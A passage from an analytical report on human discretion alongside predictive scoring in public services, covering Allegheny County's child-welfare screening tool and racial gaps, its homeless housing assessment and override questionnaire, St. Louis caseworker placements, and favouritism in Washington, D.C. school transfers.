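Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect reports from before and after the county adopted the tool, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved a white child and no Black child. Before the tool, the county investigated Black reports 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar allegations, callers, children and risk scores, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

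This difference-in-differences design takes the change in the investigation rate for reports about Black children and subtracts the change for reports about white children, so anything that affected both equally cancels out. The remainder is the tool's effect on the gap only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that assumption because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, while other things were changing. At the end of 2014, for example, Pennsylvania widened its definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjust for the type of allegation and caller, and they find no consistent trend in the gap before the tool was introduced. They also note that the effect varies with the risk score, so a rival explanation would have to vary in the same way. That makes a general change in attitudes less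 likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the county handled serious cases.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison in abuse reports. These always lead to an investigation, so the AFST cannot explain changes in the racial gap among them. After subtracting those changes, they estimate that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The county's abuse records from before 2015 no longer exist, so there are only 19 months of data from before the tool.

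### How both findings can be true

The studies compare decisions made by screeners without the tool, by screeners with it, and by the tool alone. The table shows the racial gap in investigations under each approach, in percentage points. The studies differ in the periods they cover and in whether they count children or reports, so it is safer to compare across a row than down a column.

| Analysis | Screeners without the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone |
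|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

A tool with a wide racial gap of its own could still narrow the gap in screeners' decisions. Suppose, for example, that a hotline receives 100 reports about Black children, 60 of them with high scores, and 100 about white children, 40 of them with high scores. If screeners followed the tool alone, they would investigate the high-scoring reports and close the rest, producing a gap of 20 percentage points in investigation rates.

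Before the tool, screeners investigate 60% of high-scoring reports about Black children and 50% of those about white children. For low-scoring reports, the rates are 45% and 40%. That makes 54 investigations for Black children and 44 for white children, a gap of 10. Once screeners can see the scores, they investigate 70% of high-scoring reports and 30% of low-scoring ones, whatever the child's race. Investigations stay at 54 for Black children and rise to 46 for white children, so the gap narrows to 8.

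In the example, the score narrows the gap by leading screeners to treat similar reports alike. It also widens the gap, because screeners give more weight to a score that is higher on average for Black children. The narrowing effect is slightly larger because screeners follow the score only partly. If they followed it completely, the gap would return to 20. So the AFST could have narrowed the gap in Allegheny County even though following it more strictly would have widened the gap.

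A smaller disagreement remains about whether the tool narrowed the gap at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no effect, and Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a fall of less than one point. Both studies cover shorter periods than Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, with data starting only in 2015. De-Arteaga and colleagues' estimates are also imprecise. Their estimate for reports that met the high-risk rule suggested a narrower gap but was not statistically significant. The longer study can better detect a modest change, but its yearly figures show the overall gap narrowing sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widening again.

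### The high-risk default

The gap narrowed most, and stayed narrower, among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default is to investigate. The adjusted gap there fell by 6.0 points, or 65%, to about 3 points. Even with the tool, the county closed high-risk reports about white children slightly more often than similar ones about Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default explains much of the narrowing, because it made it harder to close a high-risk report on instinct.

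The software fault is a problem for that explanation, because in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data it hid the high-risk flag on most reports that should have had it. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, which is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis. They also sort reports by scores recomputed with a later version of the tool, so even working software would not have flagged some of the reports they classify as high-risk. The narrowing among these reports is fairly well supported, but its cause is less clear. In the Colorado trial, which had no default, Grimon and Mills found that the gap narrowed among low-risk children instead.

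The racial gap seems to have narrowed partly because officials investigated more white families. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, the share of Black children reported to the hotline who were investigated barely changed, from 50.5% before the tool to 50.2% after it.

Even if the default helped, removing supervisors' power to override it could widen the overall racial gap in investigations. Suppose, for illustration, that supervisors investigate 78% of high-risk reports about Black children and 75% of those about white children. Making all these investigations compulsory would close this gap. But in Stapleton and colleagues' data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children met the high-risk rule, so the overall investigation rate would rise by about 7 points for Black children and 5 for white children. The county-wide gap would grow by about 2 points unless the county cut other investigations.

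Cheng and colleagues advise caution even about partial automation such as the high-risk flag, because it may discourage useful disagreement. The evidence on defaults that supervisors can override is more favorable than this advice suggests, but there is little support for making the default binding.

### Missed dangers and needless investigations

A narrower gap would not be worth having if it came from the county making worse decisions, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted both kinds of error separately by race. A false negative is a closed report after which a child is removed within six months. A false positive is an investigation that leads to no removal within six months or, under a second definition, confirms no allegation. Each figure is a share of all neglect reports for that race.

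| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positives (no removal) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positives (nothing confirmed) | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All the rates fell, so one group's gain doesn't seem to have made the other worse off. But false negatives fell by 22% for white reports and only 11% for Black ones. The difference between the races stayed at about 1.5 points.

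The fall in false negatives may also have little to do with the tool. Among abuse reports, the share followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8% to 4.3% for white children and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black children. These declines, of about 25% and 20%, are at least as large as the declines in false negatives. If courts were removing fewer children generally, fewer closed neglect reports would have been followed by a removal, whatever screeners did.

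The fall in false positives is more convincing, because fewer removals would push that number up. The fall came from reports with low and medium scores. Among high-risk reports, investigations without a removal became more common, although investigations that confirmed nothing became rarer. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that families may still benefit from services after such an investigation, and that missing a child in danger is much worse. But families describe investigations as frightening, invasive and stigmatising, according to *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023).

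### Objections to the studies and to the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-only policy as purely theoretical because the county never designed the AFST to work without people. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the county's assurances that it will not automate the decision, but note that critics fear it might do so to save money. The comparison with a tool-only policy is useful even if the county never automates the decision, because managers can still press staff to follow the score more closely. It cannot show what narrowed the gap after 2016, though Cheng and colleagues credit the workers, "whether or not they used information from the AFST".

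A more serious objection to both studies, and to the tool itself, is that removals may reflect bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and colleagues, in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference, so most of it arose elsewhere in the system. If Allegheny County is similar, a model trained on removals will overstate the danger to Black children, and some closures counted as false negatives were correct.

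Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the tool probably did not change how often courts wrongly remove children, so a comparison over time is still informative. That is a reasonable defence of the before-and-after changes, especially as investigators do not see the score, but it does not support the estimated size of the gap in either period. They estimate that the unwarranted gap, meaning the difference between Black and white children with the same chance of removal if left at home, fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7. If removal itself is biased against Black children, the true gap was probably larger in both periods.

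The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool's design by Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023). The audit treats apparently technical choices as policy decisions that the public never debated. One is to label a whole household by its highest-scoring child. The audit found that this method labeled 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size may contribute, since each extra child is another chance of a high score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports about Black families tend to involve more children.

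The audit also criticizes the tool for using jail and behavioural-health records, which reflect whom those systems have targeted, and facts about the past that parents can never change. It examined a version of the tool in use in 2021 and did not assess whether screeners' decisions were fair. Its findings are therefore compatible with a narrower racial gap in investigations, and they help explain why the gap would be so wide if the tool decided alone.

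The auditors asked the county for comment twice before publication and received none. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the county's general position, which is that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities" and that the fair comparison is with the unstructured judgment it replaced. That comparison is the right one for deciding whether to keep the tool, but it does not answer the complaint that a different design might have narrowed the gap further.

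### Who built the tool and who studied it

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 study with a third researcher, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. They disclose this, along with interests in a data-consulting company. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless lists an earlier draft of the study among "other independent studies".

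The summary also covers a second evaluation, which the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who wrote the 2019 evaluation. They found that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but the summary does not mark this result as statistically significant. Their later period, October 2019 to March 2021, was mostly during the pandemic.

Cheng and colleagues did their analysis independently but relied on the county for data and access to its staff. Chouldechova, one of De-Arteaga's coauthors, had earlier written a paper about the tool with Vaithianathan. The ACLU has long campaigned on civil rights, and the audit uses the term "family regulation system" for child welfare.

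These ties are a reason to check the numbers, and some have changed. In its account of the evidence, the county says the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports by 83%, but the 2026 paper reports a 65% reduction.

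## Housing for homeless people: a second questionnaire that can raise a score

Allegheny County also ranks homeless people with a predictive model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). Its housing staff have less room to depart from the score than its neglect screeners do. Their main option is to give a client a questionnaire that produces a second score, the Alt-AHA. The higher of the two scores counts, so the questionnaire can raise a person's priority but not lower it.

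### Why the county dropped its interview score

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires localities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people with a standard tool and put the most vulnerable first. Allegheny County uses its ranking mainly for two programs: permanent supportive housing, which comes with services and has no time limit, and rapid rehousing, which combines rental assistance with help finding a home. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) states that about 500 households are waiting for a program in any given month, and that fewer than one in three of those assessed in the previous year had enrolled. The department's *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021) reports that intake staff had to learn how to say no.

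Until 2020 the county ranked people by the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), the most common assessment tool in the country. Staff asked each client about matters such as drug use, risky sex and self-harm, and the answers produced a score from 1 to 16. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that former clients objected to the 45-minute interview. A county analysis in 2018 found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and other researchers had found the tool racially biased.

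The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compares tools by AUC, the chance that a tool gives someone who later has a given outcome a higher score than someone who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%. The department reports AUCs of 57–59% for the VI-SPDAT and 66–72% for the current AHA in predicting jail bookings, psychiatric inpatient stays and frequent emergency-room visits. The AHA is clearly better, but it will still often rank two people in the wrong order.

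### From records to a place

The AHA began with three models, one for each of those outcomes. Each model uses county records to rate a client's risk from 1 to 20. The software converts the three ratings to points, adds them up and divides clients into ten groups, with 10 as the riskiest. The models use age and gender but not race.

A high score does not guarantee housing. Staff also check which programs a client is eligible for, which can depend on disability, military service and chronic homelessness. They remove people from the waiting list after 45 days without contact, unless the person is in a shelter or an outreach program. When a housing provider has an opening, the county refers someone from the list, but the client may decline or be in hospital or jail.

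Staff also depart from the list for practical reasons. Castillo, Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, audited the system shortly before its launch. They describe an employee who tries to reach the person at the top of the list at least three times in a day and then moves on to the next. A second employee, who matches people to resources, works near the top of the list in whatever order is manageable. Both employees affect who gets housed, though neither is disagreeing with a score.

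### When staff use the questionnaire

The Alt-AHA consists of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the AHA's three original outcomes, reworded to be less distressing. Cheng and colleagues list four cases in which staff must use it:

- The county has less than 90 days of history for the client.
- The client moved to the county within the last 90 days.
- The client has not lived in the county consistently.
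- The client is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services.

Staff must use the second questionnaire in some cases, as a fallback. They sometimes also use it when it isn't required, and only those uses are overrides. They must always record a reason.

Workers may have less freedom in practice than the rule suggests. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed four county workers, five staff of non-profit organisations and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They give the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches the AHA. One worker said that running the questionnaire was the only thing to do about a doubtful score, and that "we're really not supposed to do that". Workers can also file a special request for priority, but these requests are rare and take a lot of effort.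 One worker filed one for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3.

The workers complained mainly that the AHA can treat a lack of records as a lack of need. One gave the example of someone who stops visiting the emergency room every week because they have moved into a tent, and whose health has probably worsened. The questionnaire can catch such a case if the person answers frankly, but it can also reward people who know what to say. One formerly homeless participant attributed their place to being "a really good test taker".

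### Why a second score tends to help

Taking the higher of two scores favours anyone who gets a second one, even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 and the two are unrelated. A client with one score will average 5.5 and have a 10% chance of a 10, while a client who keeps the higher of two will average 7.15 and have a 19% chance of a 10. The higher chance of a 10 matters most, because single people who score 10 are the most likely to get a place, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

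Every client who moves up the list also pushes someone else down. Suppose six people are waiting, three units are free now and one more comes free each month. A worker doubts client F's score of 3 and uses the second questionnaire, which gives an 8.

| Client | AHA score | When housed | Score that counts after F's questionnaire | When housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Now | 10 | Now |
| B | 9 | Now | 9 | Now |
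| C | 7 | Now | 7 | In 1 month |
| D | 6 | In 1 month | 6 | In 2 months |
| E | 5 | In 2 months | 5 | In 3 months |
| F | 3 | In 3 months | 8 | Now |

F is housed three months sooner, and C, D and E each wait a month longer. On a real list, new clients with high scores keep arriving, so a person who drops one place may never reach the top.

If the aim is to house the people at greatest risk, the change is right only if F is at greater risk than C. The worker has talked to F but may never have met C, who might also have scored higher on the questionnaire. If F had scored 2 on it, F's score would have stayed at 3, so C, D and E could only lose from F's second assessment.

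### Who took the questionnaire and who enrolled

Cheng and colleagues examined 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from January 2018 to March 2022. About a third took place after the AHA launched in August 2020. (The lead author is not the Cheng who led the 2022 study of racial gaps in neglect screening.) They measured enrollment with a housing provider, which does not always mean moving in.

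| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Average AHA score, after its launch | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Took the questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Average questionnaire score | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Enrolled, among those assessed by questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The racial gap in enrollment did not shrink when the AHA replaced the VI-SPDAT, even though the AHA scores Black and white clients more equally. Under the VI-SPDAT, white clients had scored higher on average (8.4 against 7.5), and people with the same score had enrolled at similar rates whatever their race, so more equal scores might have been expected to narrow the gap. Enrollment did begin to rise with AHA scores, as intended, whereas before the change it had been largely unrelated to AHA scores calculated in retrospect. Among clients ranked by the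 AHA, Black and white people enrolled at similar rates, and most of the remaining gap came from the questionnaire group.

Staff used the questionnaire in 399 assessments, or 18% of those after the launch. The county had expected to have too little data in only about 5% of cases, although that estimate was not limited to single adults. Cheng and colleagues report that the questionnaire score counted in 370 of the 399, though their percentages by race work out to about 314. The difference may come from cases where the two scores were equal.

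Neither figure shows that the questionnaire usually corrected a score that was too low, because clients who took it often started with an AHA score of 1 to 3, and almost any second score is higher than a 2. The two scores were also uncorrelated (Spearman's ρ = −0.02). If both were good at predicting the same harms, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the other, so at least one of them probably ranks this group poorly. The AHA is the more likely one, because most of these clients had sparse records. But the county tested the questionnaire's accuracy on past VI-SPDAT interviews, which may not show how well it works for newcomers.

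Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparity and did not test which score was right. A partial test looks feasible because most people who took the questionnaire did not enroll. Researchers could check whether the AHA or the Alt-AHA better predicted these people's later jail bookings and hospital stays. The county also records which caseworker handled each assessment. If clients reach caseworkers more or less at random, researchers could compare caseworkers who use the questionnaire often with those who rarely do, as Angelova and colleagues did with strict and lenient bail judges.

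### Required and discretionary uses

Staff were probably required to give most of the questionnaires. The rule required one for clients with less than 90 days of county history, who made up about 9% of Black clients and 18% of white clients. If staff always followed the rule, these clients account for roughly three quarters of the questionnaires in each group. About 3% of Black clients and 6 or 7% of white clients would then have taken the questionnaire for other reasons, some of which also made it mandatory.

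The recorded reasons are consistent with this. Common reasons for both races included living in the county only some of the time and having poor data, both of which require the questionnaire. Another common reason for Black clients was having no identification number in the county's system at first contact, which amounts to having no history. For white clients, another was low use of services, which is not on the list of reasons that require the questionnaire.

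Low use of services is therefore the recorded reason that most clearly shows discretion, and it seems to have helped white clients more often. It is a sensible reason, since the workers in Kuo and colleagues' interviews worried about the same thing. But a client may also use few services because they need few, and the records don't show when this is the case. Cheng and colleagues' regressions combine required and discretionary uses of the second questionnaire, so they can't show whether staff used their discretion differently for Black and white clients.

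### Why the racial gap is hard to explain

Data quality explains much of why white clients were twice as likely to take the questionnaire, but not why they enrolled more often afterwards. Among people who took it, those with thin records were less likely to enroll than others with the same score. White clients had thinner records, which should have lowered their enrollment. When Cheng and colleagues adjust for data quality, the racial gap in enrollment gets slightly wider.

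Part of the gap comes from the questionnaire itself, on which white clients scored a point higher on average. These clients may have been at greater risk, or the questionnaire may have carried over some of the bias of the VI-SPDAT, from which its questions came.

Eligibility is another possible explanation. White clients were more likely than Black clients to be chronically homeless (38.6% vs. 35.4%) and to have a disability (93.9% vs. 91.0%), though less likely to be veterans. These factors can decide whether someone enrolls, as none of the 28 people in the questionnaire group without a recorded disability did.

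Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to eligibility, but their estimates give this limited support. Among clients with the same score and data quality, a Black client's odds of enrolling were about 0.50 times a white client's. Adjusting for eligibility, age and gender raises this ratio only to 0.57, and allowing for changes over time lowers it again to 0.52. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap stops being statistically significant mainly because the estimate becomes less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 estimate runs from about 0.25 to 1.1, so Black clients' odds could have been anywhere from a quarter of white clients' odds to slightly higher.

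The sample is too small to narrow that range much. The published percentages imply that only 14 to 21 Black clients in the questionnaire group enrolled, depending on whether the 15.4% covers everyone who took the questionnaire or only those whose score on it counted. The gap could also have arisen after scoring, when staff tried to reach people, providers chose whom to enroll, or clients turned down offers.

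The comparison with the VI-SPDAT years has another weakness: the county introduced the AHA during the pandemic, while it was also changing its programs to reduce homelessness. Vaithianathan, who led the AHA's development, is one of the study's authors, and Chouldechova had commented on the methods used to build it. These connections are little reason to distrust a finding that the tool did not narrow the racial gap.

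### A new score and an old questionnaire

The county changed the AHA in August 2025, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, and described the changes in the January 2026 methodology report. The main change was a fourth model, which predicts whether a person will use a shelter or have contact with a street outreach team within a year. It makes up half the score, with a top rating earning 15 points, as many as top ratings for jail, psychiatric stays and emergency visits combined. The old AHA predicted homelessness little better than guessing, with an AUC of 54%, while the new one has an AUC of 68%.

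The county also retrained the models on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024, up from 9,213. Housing may prevent the harms that the AHA predicts, so a model trained on people who got housing could underestimate the risk for similar people who don't get it. To avoid this selective labels problem, the county trained only on people who did not get housing and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people who did. The weights cannot correct for differences between the two groups that are missing from the county's records, such as something staff learned in conversation that led them to house someone.

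The update lowered the share of women among single people with the top-priority score of 10 from 30% to 23%, because homeless men are more likely than women to be homeless again within a year. The shares of Black and white clients barely changed.

The update also makes the two scores harder to compare. The questionnaire comes from models of the three original outcomes and barely predicts future homelessness (AUC 55%), which is half of what the AHA measures. If the higher score still counts, the questionnaire can nevertheless move a client up the list. A worker who uses it for someone with good records may then be changing the purpose of the ranking as well as correcting it.

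### Caseworkers' choices in St. Louis

Caseworkers' judgment looks better in evidence from before formal scoring. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied 12,546 placements in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014. Caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers inferred one by training a decision tree, with at most four levels of questions, to predict each household's placement from facts such as income, age and calls to the homelessness hotline. They treated the tree as the caseworkers' rule of thumb and any placement that did not match it as discretion.

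By this measure, caseworkers used discretion in 3,065 placements, or 24%. Pokharel and colleagues focused on two groups. In 688 cases, the tree predicted an emergency shelter, but the household got transitional housing, which is scarcer and comes with more support. In 749 cases, the reverse happened. On a score built to resemble the VI-SPDAT, both groups were less vulnerable than other households with the same prediction. Caseworkers seem to have stuck to the usual placement for the most vulnerable people.

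Pokharel and colleagues then estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of becoming homeless again, compared with a shelter. The households that caseworkers moved up stood to gain more than random groups of the same size, drawn from households the tree would have sent to a shelter. The households they moved down did not stand to lose significantly more or less than comparable random groups. Caseworkers had no access to these estimates, so the researchers conclude that experience helped caseworkers identify people who would benefit.

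That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as discretion. A more complex model using the same records predicted placements much better than the short tree, raising the AUC from 77% to 95% for shelters and from 88% to 94% for transitional housing. Much of what looked like discretion may therefore have been caseworkers consistently applying a more detailed rule. Other mismatches could have occurred because a building was full or a client refused a placement. The estimated benefits also come from a model, and they could be wrong if something missing from the records affected both the placement and the household's later housing.

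Even if the estimates are right, many of these upgrades might be mistakes under HUD's later rules. Caseworkers moved up households that were less vulnerable but would benefit more, while HUD now tells localities to put the most vulnerable first.

A follow-up by Pokharel and colleagues, using St. Louis data from 2008 to 2014, found that timing also mattered. Each additional exit from transitional housing in the previous week lowered the odds of moving a household down to a shelter by about 5%, so placements seem to have depended partly on what had just become free. The odds of a placement that deviated from the inferred rule were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. Pokharel and colleagues treat the calendar results as descriptive, because harder cases may wait over the weekend.

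### Discretion in other housing systems

Other localities give staff more direct power over the list. Under ACEH's *Coordinated Entry Access Points*, the program director may move someone to the top if a medical condition threatens their life or limb, usually at a case conference but sometimes by email. Unlike the Alt-AHA, this provision requires no second score, and an outsider would need the conference notes to judge whether the director was right. The policy does not show how often directors use this power or who benefits.

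The Allegheny County and St. Louis studies do not cover ordinary public housing. Where a landlord ranks applicants by points, an auditor could compare the ranked list with the tenancies granted and ask the landlord to explain each home let out of order. This would measure discretion more directly than the St. Louis study could, because the auditor would know the official order instead of having to infer it.

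## School places given outside the lottery

Lottery numbers are random, so nobody can complain that one misjudged a child, as a housing worker might complain about a model's score for a client. Washington, D.C. fills many school places by lottery, but the chancellor, who runs the city's school system, may also place a child directly. The city's inspector general has investigated how one chancellor used that power in 2015, and how the next chancellor's child changed schools in 2017 without anyone formally using the power.

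### How the lottery fills a school

From kindergarten on, every child in Washington may attend the school assigned to their home address. Families who want a different school, or a preschool place, list up to 12 schools in order. According to My School DC's *FAQ*, the program gives each child a random number and tries to place each child at their first choice. If a school has too many applicants, children with priority there, such as those with a sibling at the school, come first, and random numbers decide among the rest. A child who misses out competes for their second choice on equal terms with the children who listed that school first, so families lose nothing by putting a popular school at the top. Selective high schools rank their own applicants instead.

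Suppose two schools, Oak and Elm, have two places each, and five children apply. Lower numbers win, and Dee has a sister at Oak.

| Child | Random number | First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | Oak | Elm | Oak |
| Ben | 2 | Oak | Elm | Elm |
| Cal | 3 | Elm | Oak | Elm |
| Dee | 4 | Oak | Elm | Oak |
| Eve | 5 | Elm | Oak | No place |

Dee comes first at Oak because of her sister, and Ana gets the other place. Ben moves on to Elm, where his lottery number is better than Eve's, so he takes the place she provisionally held. Ben joins the waiting list for Oak, and Eve joins the waiting lists for both schools, behind Ben at Oak.

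In August, Ana moves away and gives up her place at Oak. If Oak follows its waiting list, Ben moves there from Elm and Eve takes his place at Elm. If the chancellor instead gives Ana's place to Fay, who never entered the lottery, Ben stays at Elm and Eve is left with her neighbourhood school. Both Ben and Eve are then worse off, and Eve loses more, even though Ben was next in line at Oak.

An official can give Fay an extra place without taking one from another child only if Oak would not have admitted anyone else. If Oak has room for an extra child, Ben was first in line for that place too.

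Waiting lists for schools in Washington, D.C., are long. In the lottery for 2026–27, 15,621 of 20,987 applicants received an offer, and 9,864, fewer than half of all applicants, got their first choice, according to *My School DC Releases Results of Common Lottery System* (2026) from OSSE, the city's education office.

### What an override can correct

An override can fix two kinds of mistake in a school lottery. The rules may ignore a hardship, for example by giving priority to siblings but not to a child with an illness that only one school can accommodate. There may also be a clerical error, such as a registrar failing to record a sibling. A child's later grades can't show that the draw itself was wrong, because it was random.

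Officials can check both with documents when the family asks for a place, which avoids most of the selective labels problem. It is harder to tell whether they treat similar families alike. A placement may meet a real need and still be unfair if officials would have turned down a stranger with the same need and evidence.

Washington already has rules for many hardships. DC Public Schools' *SY26-27 District of Columbia Public Schools Enrollment and Lottery Handbook* (2025) describes four teams that place children outside the lottery, including some children with disabilities and victims of crime. Children of military families living on bases in the city may attend any school that has room if they meet its admission criteria. The lottery also reserves some places for children at risk of academic failure. The chancellor's discretion is for hardships these rules don't cover.

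### Kaya Henderson's placements in 2015

Before 2017, the regulation required only that a chancellor's discretionary transfer be in the student's best interests and promote the overall interests of the school system. Almost any request from a worried parent could meet the first condition, and the second was too vague to restrict the chancellor much.

Kaya Henderson was chancellor from 2010 to 2016. The inspector general, Daniel Lucas, found that she gave preferential treatment to seven of the ten people who asked her for placements in the 2015 season. The seven were four government officials, a school principal, the head of a foundation that worked with the school system, and a former classmate of Henderson's. DCist, a local news site, summarised the confidential report after The Washington Post obtained it.

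Henderson turned down the other three. One was a deaf immigrant who wanted her daughter to attend a school where she could practise sign language. Another was a teacher who wanted her child to go to school near her work. The third was the director of a city agency, so a senior job did not guarantee a place.

Henderson said she had made "a very limited number" of placements in extraordinary circumstances, but she acknowledged to investigators that she had given officials' children special treatment. When asked about her help for the city administrator, a senior aide to the mayor, she said officials "do not necessarily get paid as much as we should". That reason is unrelated to a child's needs, and it would apply equally to many families who could not have reached her.

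The city administrator's case is the closest to a clerical correction. According to the report, the lottery had offered his children places at an elementary school, but he missed the enrolment deadline and Henderson authorised a transfer so they could attend. Nuckols (2017) reported for the Associated Press that Mayor Muriel Bowser objected to his being listed among the recipients of transfers, and that the inspector general's office said it would correct a misstatement. Even on the report's account, the children had won their places fairly. But under the lottery's rules, a family that misses the deadline can lose its place to the next child on the waiting list, and most parents cannot ask the chancellor to restore it.

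The investigation covered only 2015, so nobody knows how Henderson decided requests in her other years. Ten requests is a small number in a city where thousands of families end up on waiting lists. Knowing that they could ask the chancellor may have helped families more than any favouritism she showed among those who asked.

The inspector general sent the findings to the mayor in February 2017 and a short memo to the city council in April. A television station broke the story at the end of that month, according to the Associated Press (2017). The inspector general had withheld the full report, ostensibly to protect the children and because the parents were not accused of wrongdoing. In October the city's ethics board reprimanded Henderson for creating the appearance of failing to act impartially (D.C. Board of Ethics and Government Accountability, *K. Henderson Negotiated Disposition*, 2017).

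### Tighter rules

In May 2017 Bowser suspended discretionary transfers for 30 days. In June Antwan Wilson, who had become chancellor in February, issued a new policy known as Directive 103. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Significant Activity Report* (2018) describes the policy in detail.

A parent had to explain in writing why the child needed the transfer, why the current school could not meet that need, and how the move would help the school system. Hardship claims needed independent evidence, for example from a doctor or social worker. After an initial screening, a committee of at least three officials considered questions such as whether only the requested school could meet the child's need and whether another solution was available. The committee also considered the requested school's situation, including whether it had space, how long its waiting list was and whether the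 transfer would help integrate it by income.

The committee made a written recommendation, and the chancellor made the final decision, also in writing. The process could take up to 25 working days. DC Public Schools' *Student Discretionary Transfer Request Form* (2018) has space for both the committee and the chancellor to give their reasons, so an auditor could see where the chancellor had rejected the committee's advice.

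The policy also barred current and former public officials, including elected officials and some well-paid city employees, from applying. The rule was blunt because an official's child can also have a serious medical problem, although officials could still request transfers for safety or military reasons. It would have stopped the transfers to four of the seven families in the Henderson case, but probably not those to the foundation head or the former classmate. Only the evidence requirements and the committee could block favours like those.

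### How Antwan Wilson's child changed schools

Wilson's child entered the lottery in early 2017 and won a place at Duke Ellington, a selective arts school. Soon after term began, the child was struggling to settle in and could not get a meeting with the principal. Wilson told investigators that he did not want to pressure his subordinates, so he asked his supervisor, Deputy Mayor Jennifer Niles, how a transfer would work.

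Niles telephoned Jane Spence, the school system's chief of secondary schools, and asked her to discuss the options with Wilson's wife. Niles said she told Spence to follow all the rules. Spence remembered getting the impression that she needed to fix the problem quickly. She did not normally handle transfers and did not know the policy. She asked Wilson's wife which school the family wanted, then had a colleague arrange a visit and a transfer to Wilson High School, which shares the chancellor's name by coincidence.

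The school's waiting list had 639 children across all four grades in March 2017, and news reports gave the total as more than 600. The list for a single grade ranged from 57 to 347 children, so the chancellor's child was placed ahead of at most 347.

The family never applied for a discretionary transfer, so there was no form, committee review or written reason. An audit of approved discretionary transfers would have missed the case. Comparing the school's enrolment with its lottery results and waiting lists could have revealed it. The inspector general learned of it from a confidential complaint.

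The inspector general found no evidence that Wilson, Niles or Spence intended to get round the rules, but concluded that their personal involvement had led to preferential treatment. Spence agreed that the child had "absolutely" received it, and said that anyone who got a call from the deputy mayor about their boss's child would see it as a special case. Niles's instruction to follow the rules made little difference, because the person who received it did not know them.

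The family might have been able to move legitimately. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General concluded that their circumstances met the criteria for a voluntary transfer, a separate process that was supposed to take no more than three school days. The placement office would have suggested schools and checked for space, and the child might have ended up somewhere else. Wilson, Niles and Spence never contacted that office. The family could also have used the neighbourhood school or applied late through the lottery, which would have put the child at the end of the waiting list.

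Niles resigned in February 2018, and Wilson followed within days. Wilson admitted in a public letter that his actions "did not align with DCPS policy" (The Washington Times, 2018). The ethics board later reprimanded Niles (DCist, *Ethics Board Reprimands Ex-D.C. Deputy Mayor of Education*).

The restrictions became part of the city's regulations in 2022, almost five years after the inspector general first recommended rulemaking. D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Out-of-Boundary Transfers* now bars transfers for public officials and lets the chancellor decide only after receiving the committee's recommendation. Requests remain confidential education records, which protects a sick child's privacy but prevents families on a waiting list from checking whether a child placed ahead of them had a stronger case.

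### Chicago's reserved places

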